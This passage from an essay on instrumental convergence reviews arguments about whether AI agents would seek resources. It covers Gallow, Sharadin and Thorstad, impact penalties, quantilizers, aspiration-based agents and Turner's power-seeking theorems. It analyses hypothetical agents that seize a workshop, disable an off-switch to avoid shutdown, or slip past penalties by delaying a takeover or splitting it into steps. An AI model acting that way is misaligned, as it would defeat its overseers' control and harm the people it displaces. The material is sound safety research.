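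He also gives an example of a goal that makes acquisition irrational. The agent wants only to deliver you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It doesn't need to hoard resources, develop advanced technology or repurpose your atoms, and doing any of this would delay the delivery. The agent does acquire the milk, so the example is about taking no more than the errand requires. It depends on the words "as soon as possible", which give the agent a reason to avoid every detour. They don't rule out every acquisition, though. If the shop is a forty-minute walk away and a neighbour's bicycle is unlocked nearby, the agent can deliver the milk fastest by taking the bicycle.

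To generalize beyond examples, Gallow represents an agent's desires as a function D that assigns each possible world a number for how much the agent likes it. A world is a complete way things might turn out, including what the agent does. D takes the place of the utility function, and P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does act A. Three conditions define what he means by sampling desires randomly. First, the expected value of D(W) is the same number, μ, for every world W. Second, D(W) is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall below it by that amount. Third, learning the value of D for some worlds gives no information about its value for the others.

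Gallow proves from these conditions that, for any two acts A and B, the agent is just as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. Any desires that favour A can be flipped around μ, so that a world worth μ + 3 becomes worth μ − 3. The flipped desires favour B by the same margin and are just as probable as the originals. For example, the agent is just as likely to prefer taking over the workshop to staying at the desk as the reverse.

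When an agent has three or more acts to choose from, some can be more likely than others to be the best, even if every pair is evenly matched. Gallow finds three biases, one of which is towards acts that leave less to chance, if the values of worlds follow a normal distribution. The expected utility of an act that might lead to many different worlds is an average over all of them, so it is less often the highest or the lowest. The spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √(Σ P_A(W)²), where P_A(W) is the probability that act A leads to world W. This square root is 1 for an act with a single certain result and ½ for an act with four equally likely ones. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being chosen, in order from the one that leaves least to chance to the one that leaves most.

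The agent also leans towards keeping its present desires and choosing acts that leave it more choices later. Suppose it is offered 100 prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game. It has one plan for each prize, and 99 of the 100 plans involve waiting on the first day. If every plan is equally likely to be the best, the agent waits that day with a probability of 99 per cent.

Gallow denies that this bias amounts to a bias towards resources, even though money and energy keep options open. He gives a counterexample about survival, in which an agent can either choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. Because more plans begin with pulling the trigger, an agent with randomly sampled desires that sticks to its plans is much more likely to pull it than to play safe. So having more possible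 choices later is not the same as being more likely to survive. Gallow thinks it isn't the same as having more resources either, though the two may coincide in particular decisions. He also sees no reason why acquiring resources should generally leave less to chance. He therefore denies that we should think an agent with random desires is more likely than not to acquire them.

The argument is careful, but two things limit what follows from it. First, the result concerns an agent whose goal we don't know. Gallow also proves that an agent with random desires, choosing between n acts, favours any given act with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is a quarter when there are three acts. Such an agent would therefore choose the frugal policy in the workshop at least a quarter of the time, whereas an agent that wants only ten paperclips never chooses it while the shop is open.

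Gallow's final conclusion is also weaker than the denial of better than even odds suggests. He writes that for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely to pursue them than not. Bostrom claimed only that these means are useful in a wide range of situations, so he could agree that such decisions exist. A proof that they are common would be a problem for his claim, but Gallow says that he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face.

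### Whole plans and first moves

Before the paper came out, Gallow posted a draft online to collect objections. One reader objected that none of his models includes an action like those on Bostrom's list. Acquiring resources puts an agent in a better position for later choices, and a model of a single choice between two acts doesn't include any later choices.

Gallow replied that he had been trying to prove results about every possible decision, not a particular one, and that he had extended those results to decisions with several stages. An agent that settles on a complete plan at the start and keeps to it is in effect making one choice between plans, so the theorem about pairs applies. This answers the complaint as it stood, because the theorem covers a plan that begins by buying wire just as it covers any other plan.

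The reader then gave a better version of the objection, which is that the theorem compares one whole plan with another, while the interesting question is whether the best plan is likely to begin with an acquisition. The two questions can have very different answers, as the 100 outcomes show. Suppose the agent values each outcome independently of the others and is equally likely to like any of them best. It is then as likely to prefer any given frugal outcome to any given acquisitive one as the reverse, which is Gallow's theorem. But 95 of the 100 outcomes are acquisitive, so 95 per cent of the time its favourite will be one of them and it will begin by acquiring something.

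Gallow would accept the arithmetic, which is the bias towards having more choices that he describes. The remaining dispute is over whether acquiring resources opens up more outcomes than it closes off, and by how much. My figures of 95 and 5 assume that it does.

The reader proposed a more realistic world, described by 1,000 numbers that the agent can edit over a million steps. Each edit normally changes a number by 0.01, but if the agent spends its first step on better technology, each later edit changes a number by 0.1. The agent has the same number of actions either way, so a preference for technology couldn't come from having more of them. The reader thought it clear that most random goals would favour the technology. Gallow replied that he had no idea, because plans that seek power may be more numerous but also less predictable, and he couldn't tell which bias would be stronger.

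Whether the reader is right depends largely on Gallow's assumption that how much an agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes another. For example, suppose we don't know what temperature an agent wants in a room. A small dial offers it 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and a large one offers 10, 20 or 30. If how much it likes each setting is independent of how much it likes the others, both dials give it three chances of a temperature it likes, and the large dial has no advantage. But an agent that likes 20 degrees probably likes 19 and 21 about as much. If we treat those three as equally good, the small dial gives it only one real chance, while the large dial still gives it three, and the best setting for two agents out of three will be 10 or 30.

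Several other readers of the draft objected to the independence assumption because they expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Assuming independence is the same mistake as drawing the ten pen colours separately. Without that assumption, the power to make larger changes is useful for many more goals, which supports Bostrom's argument. But the reader who described the world of 1,000 numbers didn't prove that an agent would pursue technology there under most goals, and assumed that the agent could get technology in a single step. If developing it took half the million steps, or if somebody might switch the agent off for trying, the answer could change.

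I think the reply shows that the theorem about pairs isn't evidence that agents won't acquire resources, but it doesn't establish that they will. Gallow chose random desires mainly to be fair to the other side. When another reader doubted his model, he said he had picked the most natural distribution he could think of, and would like to hear of a better one from anyone who believes that most desires favour acquisition.

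### What it takes to promote a goal

Nathaniel Sharadin thinks the argument goes wrong at an earlier step, the idea that resources "promote" an agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning as the claim that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. This reasoning seems less plausible once one tries to specify what "promotes" means.

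The obvious answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is doing nothing, all three policies in the workshop promote the goal of ten paperclips, since an idle agent makes none, and we can't use this comparison to predict which policy the agent will follow. If the baseline is what the agent would otherwise do, the results are odd. Suppose two drawers hold equally good wire, and the agent would use the left drawer if it didn't use the right. Using the right drawer then fails to promote the goal, even if it guarantees ten clips. Sharadin's own example is a job applicant who is sure to get the post by writing to either the head of department or the dean.

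He concludes that promotion always involves a contrast. Doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given the first than given the second. In the workshop, buying wire and a camera rather than using what is on the desk promotes the goal, because it raises the chance of success from 98 to 99.5 per cent. Seizing the building rather than buying wire and a camera promotes the goal only if the takeover has a better than 99.5 per cent chance of working.

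Saying that an action promotes a goal can mislead if the alternative is left out. Sharadin imagines a man called Brett who, almost whatever he wants, is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. It would be misleading to report this as "Brett has a reason to eat people", and it should worry his neighbours only if they expect him to face a choice between these two meals. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources rather than none may well promote almost any goal, but an agent will rarely have only those two options. The alarming claim would be that acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources promotes almost any goal, and Sharadin thinks this is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a dollar will do as well as a million, and if someone wants to be middle-class, getting a million would defeat that goal.

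For a maximiser, the gum example works only if the chance of getting gum is exactly the same with one dollar as with a million, or if the million is a nuisance to get. Exactly equal chances are unlikely. The price might have gone up since yesterday, so a second dollar would help, and a million could persuade the owner to open a closed shop. The example still works because it specifies "right now", and nobody can acquire a million dollars on the way to the shop.

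Sharadin makes this point himself about open-ended goals such as calculating the digits of pi. He grants that having more resources may always help with such a goal, but denies that trying to get them always does, because pursuing extreme resources is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways. This is a better argument than the gum example, and it also applies to the goal of making ten paperclips, since an agent that tried to take over and failed would end up with none. How far it applies to a superintelligence depends on how likely such an agent is to fail, which we can't learn from any account of promotion.

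He also suggests that people could keep agents away from the dangerous choice by making moderate resources easy to get, such as by giving every agent a basic income. In the workshop, this would mean leaving a spare roll of wire and a camera on the desk. The frugal policy then succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time, and the maximiser has no reason to visit the shop. But the gift doesn't make taking the building any less attractive, and the maximiser would still do it if a takeover were certain to succeed.

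On another account of promotion, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. Each clip the agent bends brings the world nearer to containing ten. Adding a spare roll of wire to a world with ten clips doesn't make it match the goal any better. On this account, the agent has no reason to buy the spare wire or take the building unless the goal itself involves having them.

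That would be a strong result if the account were right, but the account by itself seems to prove too much. If the desk were bare, fetching wire would leave the number of clips at zero, yet surely the agent would still have a reason to fetch some. Sharadin allows that acquisition fits a goal better when the goal can't be reached without it. The spare roll isn't necessary in that way, but it still prevents 150 failures in 10,000 attempts. He acknowledges that defenders of the matching account usually add that raising the probability of success can also promote a goal, which brings back the contrasts.

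For a goal scored 1 or 0, the contrasts give the same ranking as expected utility, so Sharadin hasn't found a new obstacle for a maximiser. His contribution is to show that one comparison implies little about another. A roll of wire is enough to pass Arbital's test for convergence, but that doesn't support the claim that extreme acquisition beats moderate acquisition.

He deliberately leaves aside how strong these reasons are, though he suspects they are usually very weak. In the workshop, the reason to prefer a takeover that is certain to succeed over the shop is a gain of only 0.0049. A person would ignore so small a gain, but a maximiser with no reason against takeover would act on it.

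### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's three claims clarify what the many-means argument can and can't achieve. Goal Realization is about what would help agents achieve their goals, Goal Pursuit is about what agents would pursue, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad points out that several later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, and then assume or argue that agents will pursue whatever is useful.

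The many-means argument challenges the inference from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, not Goal Realization itself. If an agent can achieve its goal without resources, their usefulness alone doesn't determine whether it will pursue them, because that also depends on how the agent chooses. The inference therefore fails, but the conclusion may still be true, since a maximiser will often pursue useful things that it could do without.

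Thorstad doubts the step because an agent usually has other goals to protect, as his bank example illustrates. Where this objection applies, it is stronger than the many-means argument because it explains why an agent would not acquire something useful.

The number of available means matters more in the step from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most ways to increase an agent's chance of making ten paperclips involve buying something from a shop, borrowing a tool or asking for help, and a defender of the catastrophic claim has to show that seizing the building is better than all of these. That is hard to show if the agent might fail, though easy if it can't. Thorstad, who also disputes the theorems meant to establish convergence by counting reward functions, takes Gallow's paper to show that the catastrophic claim requires substantial assumptions about what the agents want and how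 they work.

Thorstad then considers the most common assumption, that the agents will be misaligned, meaning roughly that they will have goals people didn't intend or wouldn't want. A slightly misaligned system, such as one that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea, would be nothing to fear. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to fear. An agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value some other goal so much that what it could achieve would outweigh that harm.

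He doubts that developers will build such agents, because language models already understand much of what people want. When he asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. The refusal is some evidence that a capable system won't necessarily follow an instruction so literally that it causes disaster. But it is weak evidence about what the system would do with real tools over a long task, because GPT-4o only had to answer a question.

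The first fault is severe in the paperclip agent, which gives no weight to the people in the workshop. The second can hardly affect it, because its goal is limited. With wire and a camera it already succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time, so no takeover can add more than 0.005 to its expected utility. Any aversion to seizing buildings that outweighed this gain would keep it out of the power supply. An agent that valued every additional clip equally would need a far stronger aversion, and no fixed aversion would stop it if it could make enough clips.

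## The case that the agent's design decides the matter

A strong enough aversion to seizing buildings would keep the paperclip agent from taking over the power supply. The designer of an agent chooses both its goal and anything that counts against pursuing it. If these choices settle what the agent does, a capable agent need not acquire resources. Acquisition comes from maximising an open-ended goal, and a designer can build an agent that does something else. Yudkowsky expects agents to acquire resources by default, but he allows for such exceptions.

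### A small task and a penalty

Arbital's entry on instrumental convergence includes an exception for an agent that can satisfy its goals with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time, and whose utility function penalises its impact on the world. Such an agent would probably acquire only the minimum it needed for its task.

Even with a bounded task, the penalty is needed to limit how much energy the agent uses. In the earlier example, where each joule of checking halved the remaining chance of failure, a maximiser would always use one more. If the agent also loses a millionth of a unit of utility for each joule, it stops after fourteen, because the fourteenth lowers the chance of failure by slightly more than one in a million and the fifteenth by slightly less.

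The penalty is not enough without the bounded task either. Suppose an agent gains one unit of utility for every clip it makes, each clip takes 100 joules, and the penalty per joule is the same as before. The penalty for each clip is then only a ten-thousandth of a unit, so the agent will keep making clips until it runs out of energy. If the designer raises the penalty above a hundredth of a unit per joule, the agent makes no clips at all. No constant penalty per joule makes this agent produce a sensible number and stop. A penalty that rose steeply with the total energy used would eventually stop it, but that amounts to another way of limiting the goal.

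The task has to be bounded in both time and effort. Making a cup of tea by five o'clock is much safer than an open-ended task such as keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, which this requirement rules out. The requirement probably also rules out proving the Riemann hypothesis, because a penalty light enough to permit the proof might also let the agent acquire supercomputers.

Designers could get the penalty wrong by attaching it to particular acts. Arbital warns that an agent may then switch to the most similar act that the rule doesn't cover. For example, an AI whose utility function rewards it for having an off-switch may build other agents that don't have one. If buying wire lowers the paperclip agent's utility, it might rent some, or persuade a colleague to buy it. One response is to penalise the agent for gaining abilities, however it gains them.

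### Penalising changes in ability

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a penalty of this kind in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They were mainly worried about designers who give an agent the wrong reward and notice too late. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, correcting its reward afterwards won't mend the machine. But the damage would also hinder the many other goals that involve things the machine could make. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a wide variety of goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it which one that is.

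The designer first picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could get on that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward for an action becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

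Here R is the original reward. The first sum adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the second sum expresses this change as a fraction of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of that fraction.

The vertical bars mean that the formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. It therefore applies to acquiring resources, since a new building makes an agent better at many tasks that are not part of its goal. Turner and colleagues also included gains because an agent that expects to be switched off can preserve its abilities by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

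To apply the formula to the workshop, suppose the designer picks three auxiliary goals: bending hooks, photographing everyone who enters the building, and heating the rooms. The next table gives invented figures for how well the agent could achieve each goal after doing nothing or following one of the three policies. It treats each policy as a single action and assumes the takeover is certain to succeed.

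| Action | Bending hooks | Photographing visitors | Heating rooms | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A: use the wire on the desk | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| B: buy wire and a camera | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C: take over the workshop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The figures for doing nothing add up to 1, so the total change needs no further scaling. The agent's score for each policy is that policy's probability of success minus λ times the total change.

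| Weight λ | Do nothing | A | B | C | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.998 | C |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.980 | B |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.800 | A |
| 100 | 0 | −0.02 | −29.0 | −199.0 | Nothing |

The agent is a maximiser in every row, yet with any weight between about 0.05 and 98 it chooses the frugal policy.

Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the weight as how wrong the designer thinks the original reward might be. They suggest that a designer might start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. In the workshop, the agent starts making clips from the wire on the desk when the weight drops from 100 to just under 98. The danger comes if the designer then decides that 200 failures in 10,000 are too many and keeps lowering the weight. Below about 0.05 the agent buys supplies, and below about 0.003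 it takes over the building.

The range of useful weights is sometimes narrower. In most of the small test worlds that Turner and colleagues built, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Reaching it also ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue anything else. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and an agent with a weight λ above 1 never finished.

The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Using the world's starting state as the baseline would be simpler, but it would penalize the agent for changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The paperclip agent might even stop a colleague from taking some wire home, because losing the wire would change what the agent could do.

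Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have been lost without the robot, so the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. If the penalty instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the robot is penalized once for the rescue and has no reason to undo it.

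But comparing single moments can make a large change look small. Suppose somebody will switch an agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which is worth 1 per step, discounted by a factor of 0.996 each step. Disabling the switch now gives a total of 250. Doing nothing now gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the agent has gained nearly everything it could. Turner and colleagues suggest following each option with several steps of doing nothing before comparing them. By then the agent that left the switch alone is off, and the difference is obvious.

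This doesn't solve the problem for resources, because the chance to acquire them may not run out. If the paperclip agent can take the workshop at any moment, it can do nothing now, take the workshop at the next step and heat the rooms almost as well. After doing nothing, its abilities are 99.6 per cent of what they would be if it had taken the workshop immediately. The total change for policy C therefore falls from 2.00 to about 0.004. In the table, a weight of 0.1 kept the agent at its desk, but with the same weight C now scores 0.9995 and wins. Waiting nine steps before making the comparison makes no difference if the agent can still take the workshop then.

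This seems the most serious objection to using the formula against acquisition. It doesn't apply to the table, which included only what the agent could do without taking anything more. A designer could calculate abilities in that way, but would have to define "taking", and part of the method's appeal was that designers didn't have to list forbidden acts. A heavier weight also helps. If the total change for A and B is close to zero, a weight above about 1.2 keeps the agent out of the building, but it still goes to the shop.

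The experiments in the 2019 paper are now mainly of historical interest. Turner and colleagues used five worlds of a few squares each, with tasks such as reaching a goal without pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The version that compared only single steps failed the off-switch test, for the reason given above. An agent that learns by exploring a tiny grid for 6,000 episodes is unlikely to face the choices of a capable one, but the result counts against the worry that a designer must know the right goal to protect it.

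Later work has tried to take the choice of weight out of the designer's hands. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, object that the original method offers no principled way to set the weight and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. It also requires the designer to calculate the best attainable result for every auxiliary goal. They replace those calculations with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and adjust the weight after every action:

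new λ = old λ + η · (harm − α).

Harm is a number from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one fully harmful one.

Overman and Bayati deliberately misaligned an agent and found that weaker overseers could restrain it on software tasks. The method also reduced ethical violations in a set of text-based games, and in both settings the violation rate was close to the target. This is useful evidence about frequent harms that are each tolerable. It is much less reassuring about a takeover, because the weight rises only after something has gone wrong, and after a successful takeover there may be nobody left to measure the harm.

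### Choosing from ordinary actions

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the quantilizer, a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor that changes how the agent chooses, whereas an impact penalty changes what it maximises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which assigns each action a probability, such as the probability that a person in the same position would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps them from the top down until their combined probability reaches a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

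When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions with some probability under the base distribution. A quantilizer modelled on a person will never take an action that the person would never take, however high the action's expected utility.

Discarding everything outside the best fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. For any cost c that is never negative, it follows that

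Σ P_q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P_base(a) · c(a).

The expected cost of using the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times that of using the base distribution. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is or which actions are dangerous. If one action in a million in the base distribution is a harmful seizure, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a seizure each time it acts.

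Suppose 90 per cent of people who have to make ten clips in the workshop use the wire on the desk, nearly all the others go to the shop, and one in a million seizes the building. Here is what quantilizers with different values of q would do, again assuming the takeover works.

| q | A: use the wire on the desk | B: buy wire and a camera | C: take over the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
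| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | Never | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | Never | Never | Always |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 almost never takes the building but almost always goes to the shop, because the rule protects only against unusual actions and buying wire is ordinary. MIRI similarly expects only that a quantilizer will be less likely to seize control of resources if the base distribution gives seizing them a very low probability. A designer who wanted an agent that acquired few resources would need a base distribution in which shopping was also rare, or a value of q so large that the agent did little better than a person.

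A quantilizer can be a good choice even for a designer who thinks the utility function is roughly right. The online post *Another view of quantilizers* gives the example of a paperclip factory. Making more clips usually makes the factory more useful to its owner, but making an extremely high number would probably be a disaster. If the designer knows only that the agent's estimates of utility are not far wrong on average across ordinary actions, a very rare action could be hugely overrated without affecting the average much, and a maximiser is likely to pick such an action. The post argues that a quantilizer is the best choice for a designer preparing for the worst errors this guarantee allows.

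The obvious objection is that the guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 1% of the actions in that distribution were seizures, and seizures had the highest expected utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would seize the building every time. The bound would still hold, but it would only limit the probability of a seizure to 100 times 1%, which is 100%.

A quantilizer can cause harm even if its base distribution contains no bad behavior. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Surgeons, for example, regularly take serious risks that the benefits usually justify. A quantilizer based on their decisions could multiply the expected harm by up to 1/q, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the benefits would grow too.

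Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Part of the problem is that small risks accumulate. If a quantilizer makes 10,000 choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a seizure, the chance of at least one seizure is about 63 per cent. Someone who made the same number of choices from the base distribution would have about a 1 per cent chance.

A quantilizer is less safe when it chooses the steps of a harmful plan separately. Suppose that taking over the workshop involves copying a key, learning the alarm code and changing the locks, and that one person in a hundred would take each step when the opportunity arose. If the steps are independent, one person in a million would take all three. But a quantilizer that chooses afresh at each step with q = 0.01 may find that the harmful step makes up the best 1 per cent of its options every time, and so take all three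 with certainty. The plan is then a million times as likely as under the base distribution, whereas choosing the whole plan at once would make it at most a hundred times as likely.

The agent could instead choose once, from complete plans, which would bring the chance of a takeover back to at most one in 10,000. But a complete plan that is excellent throughout may be extremely rare in the base distribution, and the agent has to find one before it can choose it. MIRI also mentions Taylor's suggestion of a quantilizer that has a low impact only within a specified domain. This could make it more useful elsewhere, but the designer would have to know where the danger is.

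It's not clear how to train a quantilizer either. A contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls this an open problem in an undated reply to a reader. An agent that can sample from the base distribution can approximate a quantilizer simply by drawing 100 actions and taking the best. This makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so it satisfies the same bound as q = 0.01. But if only one plan in a billion is any good, 100 draws almost certainly won't include one.

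Early experiments gave quantilizers modest support. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested them on three simulated tasks in which the reward differed from what the designer wanted. In the first, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finishing line, but its reward depended on how far to the right it was. An agent trained to maximise the reward stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, the agent was rewarded for leaning forward instead of hopping along, and the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely.

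The quantilizers outperformed the maximisers in all three tasks. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than agents that imitated human players, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators. The pinball result is particularly awkward because pinball was the only task for which Carey's theory guaranteed anything. The guarantee requires an upper limit on how much better an action can be than its reward indicates, and pinball met this condition because the neglected trick could only make things worse. Carey points out that a trained system only approximates the ideal quantilizer, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

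### Aiming for a result instead of the best one

A quantilizer still ranks more utility above less, but *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) proposes an agent for which more is not necessarily better. The user specifies a set of acceptable expected results, called an aspiration, and the agent acts so that its expected result falls within that set.

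Suppose the aspiration is exactly ten paperclips and the agent has two actions, one that produces 8 clips and one that produces 14. A maximiser that wanted clips would always take the second. An aspiration-based agent takes it with probability p, where

14p + 8(1 − p) = 10,

which makes p one third.

Most tasks take more than one step, so the agent has to decide what to aim for after each action. For each possible action, it works out the lowest and highest results it could still expect afterwards. If 10 lies between them, it can take the action and continue to aim for 10. If an action can lead to at most 8, the agent aims for 8 after taking it and balances this by giving some probability to an action that leads to more than 10. Dima and colleagues prove that an agent which repeats this procedure fulfils its original aspiration in expectation, provided that aspiration was achievable and the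 agent has an accurate model of its environment.

The method leaves the agent much freedom, because many policies have an expected result of ten clips. At each step it can choose a candidate action on any grounds, then add just enough of a counteracting action to keep the expected result on target. An agent that must maximise expected utility usually lacks this freedom, because it can use safety only to break ties.

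Dima and colleagues suggest several safety criteria for using this freedom. The agent could prefer actions that make the result less variable, or that resemble what people do in similar tasks. It could also avoid high disordering potential, a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it malfunctioned or wanted to cause chaos. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. If an agent at the desk could bring about 4 futures and an agent in control of the workshop could bring about 1,024, their disordering potentials are 2 and 10 bits. An agent that avoids high disordering potential therefore has a reason to leave the power supply alone.

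They advise against simply minimising any of these measures, because the agent would then be a maximiser again, optimising a safety measure instead of its original goal. They recommend using the measures to make some actions more probable than others, then choosing at random. Like Taylor, they reason that an action picked at random from many adequate ones is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

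An agent's expected result can be acceptable even if none of its actual results are. The agent whose actions produce 8 and 14 clips never makes ten. Extreme actions cause a more serious problem. If taking over the workshop would produce 1,000 clips, the agent could choose randomly between doing that and making 8 clips, take over the workshop about once in 500 attempts, and still make exactly ten clips on average.

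Part of the reply is that the agent can prefer policies with less variable results. The aspiration can also cover several quantities at once. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to buy ten apples or oranges in any combination and spend at most one euro per fruit. The paperclip agent could likewise be required to choose a policy with an expected result of between 9.5 and 10 clips, at most one metre of purchased wire and no seized buildings. The last condition rules out any chance of seizing a building, because a number that can't be negative has an average of zero only if it is always zero. This works well for anything the designer thinks to list, but the agent might still seize something unlisted, such as a van.

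The width of the aspiration also matters. If the wire on the desk produces 9.8 clips on average, an agent that aspires to exactly ten must acquire something at least some of the time, whereas an agent that aspires to between 9.5 and 10 can use only that wire. If the aspiration includes everything from some threshold up to the maximum, the agent starts out as a kind of satisficer, although its aspirations may later narrow and keep it away from the maximum.

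To test how much computation their method needs, Dima and colleagues generated small random worlds and counted the attempts it took to find a suitable set of starting policies. The number seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities in the aspiration, which is encouraging for using the method on larger problems. This result is no evidence that the safety criteria would restrain a capable agent, particularly since the guarantee assumes that the agent knows the probability of every result of every action.

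Heitzig has since co-written *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which proposes an AI agent that aims to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. The agent maximises this ability only softly, favouring better actions without always taking the best, which is meant to reduce the risks of over-optimisation. To measure one person's power, it takes the probability that the person could achieve each possible goal, raises each probability to an exponent greater than 1, and adds up the results. With an exponent of 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, scores 4 × (½)² = 1.

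An agent with this aim would have a direct reason not to take over the workshop, since the people who work there would then be able to do less. But the measure counts what people can do, not what the agent owns, so the agent might still acquire a great deal if that let people do more. The proposal therefore addresses the fear that agents will disempower people better than it addresses the question of whether they will be frugal. Heitzig and Potham conclude only that such an aim might be beneficial and safer than giving an agent a utility function directly.

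## What can be proved by counting goals

Impact penalties, quantilizers and aspirations are precautions against agents that would otherwise acquire too much. Whether an agent needs them depends partly on its goal, which its designers may not be sure of. Arbital suggested getting round this difficulty by counting the goals for which acquiring resources is the best policy, but did not do the counting. Alexander Turner, who led the work on penalising changes in ability, has proved theorems that count goals in a simplified world. Thorstad accepts the proofs but disputes whether a result about most goals can be used to predict what an agent with one particular goal will do.

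### States, rewards and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published 2021) describes the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function R gives every state a number, which the agent receives whenever it visits that state. Two agents in the same world can therefore differ only in which states they find rewarding and how patient they are.

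Patience is a number γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, so when γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value. When γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state. As γ approaches 1, it cares about its average reward in the long run, which depends on where it finally settles.

The paper borrows from philosophy the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Its measure is

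POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards, after discounting. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s, so its choices can't affect that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

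Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A patient agent that can choose between two states to settle in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4. Money and buildings don't appear in the formula, and they add to an agent's power only through what it can do with them.

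### One shutdown state and a room of three

Suppose a very patient agent is at a fork. If it goes left, it switches itself off forever. If it goes right, it enters a room with three states, and can move between them or stay in any of them, but can't go back. The off state and the three states in the room each have a reward drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent will go wherever the best state is, and each state is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 3 in 4 chance that it goes right.

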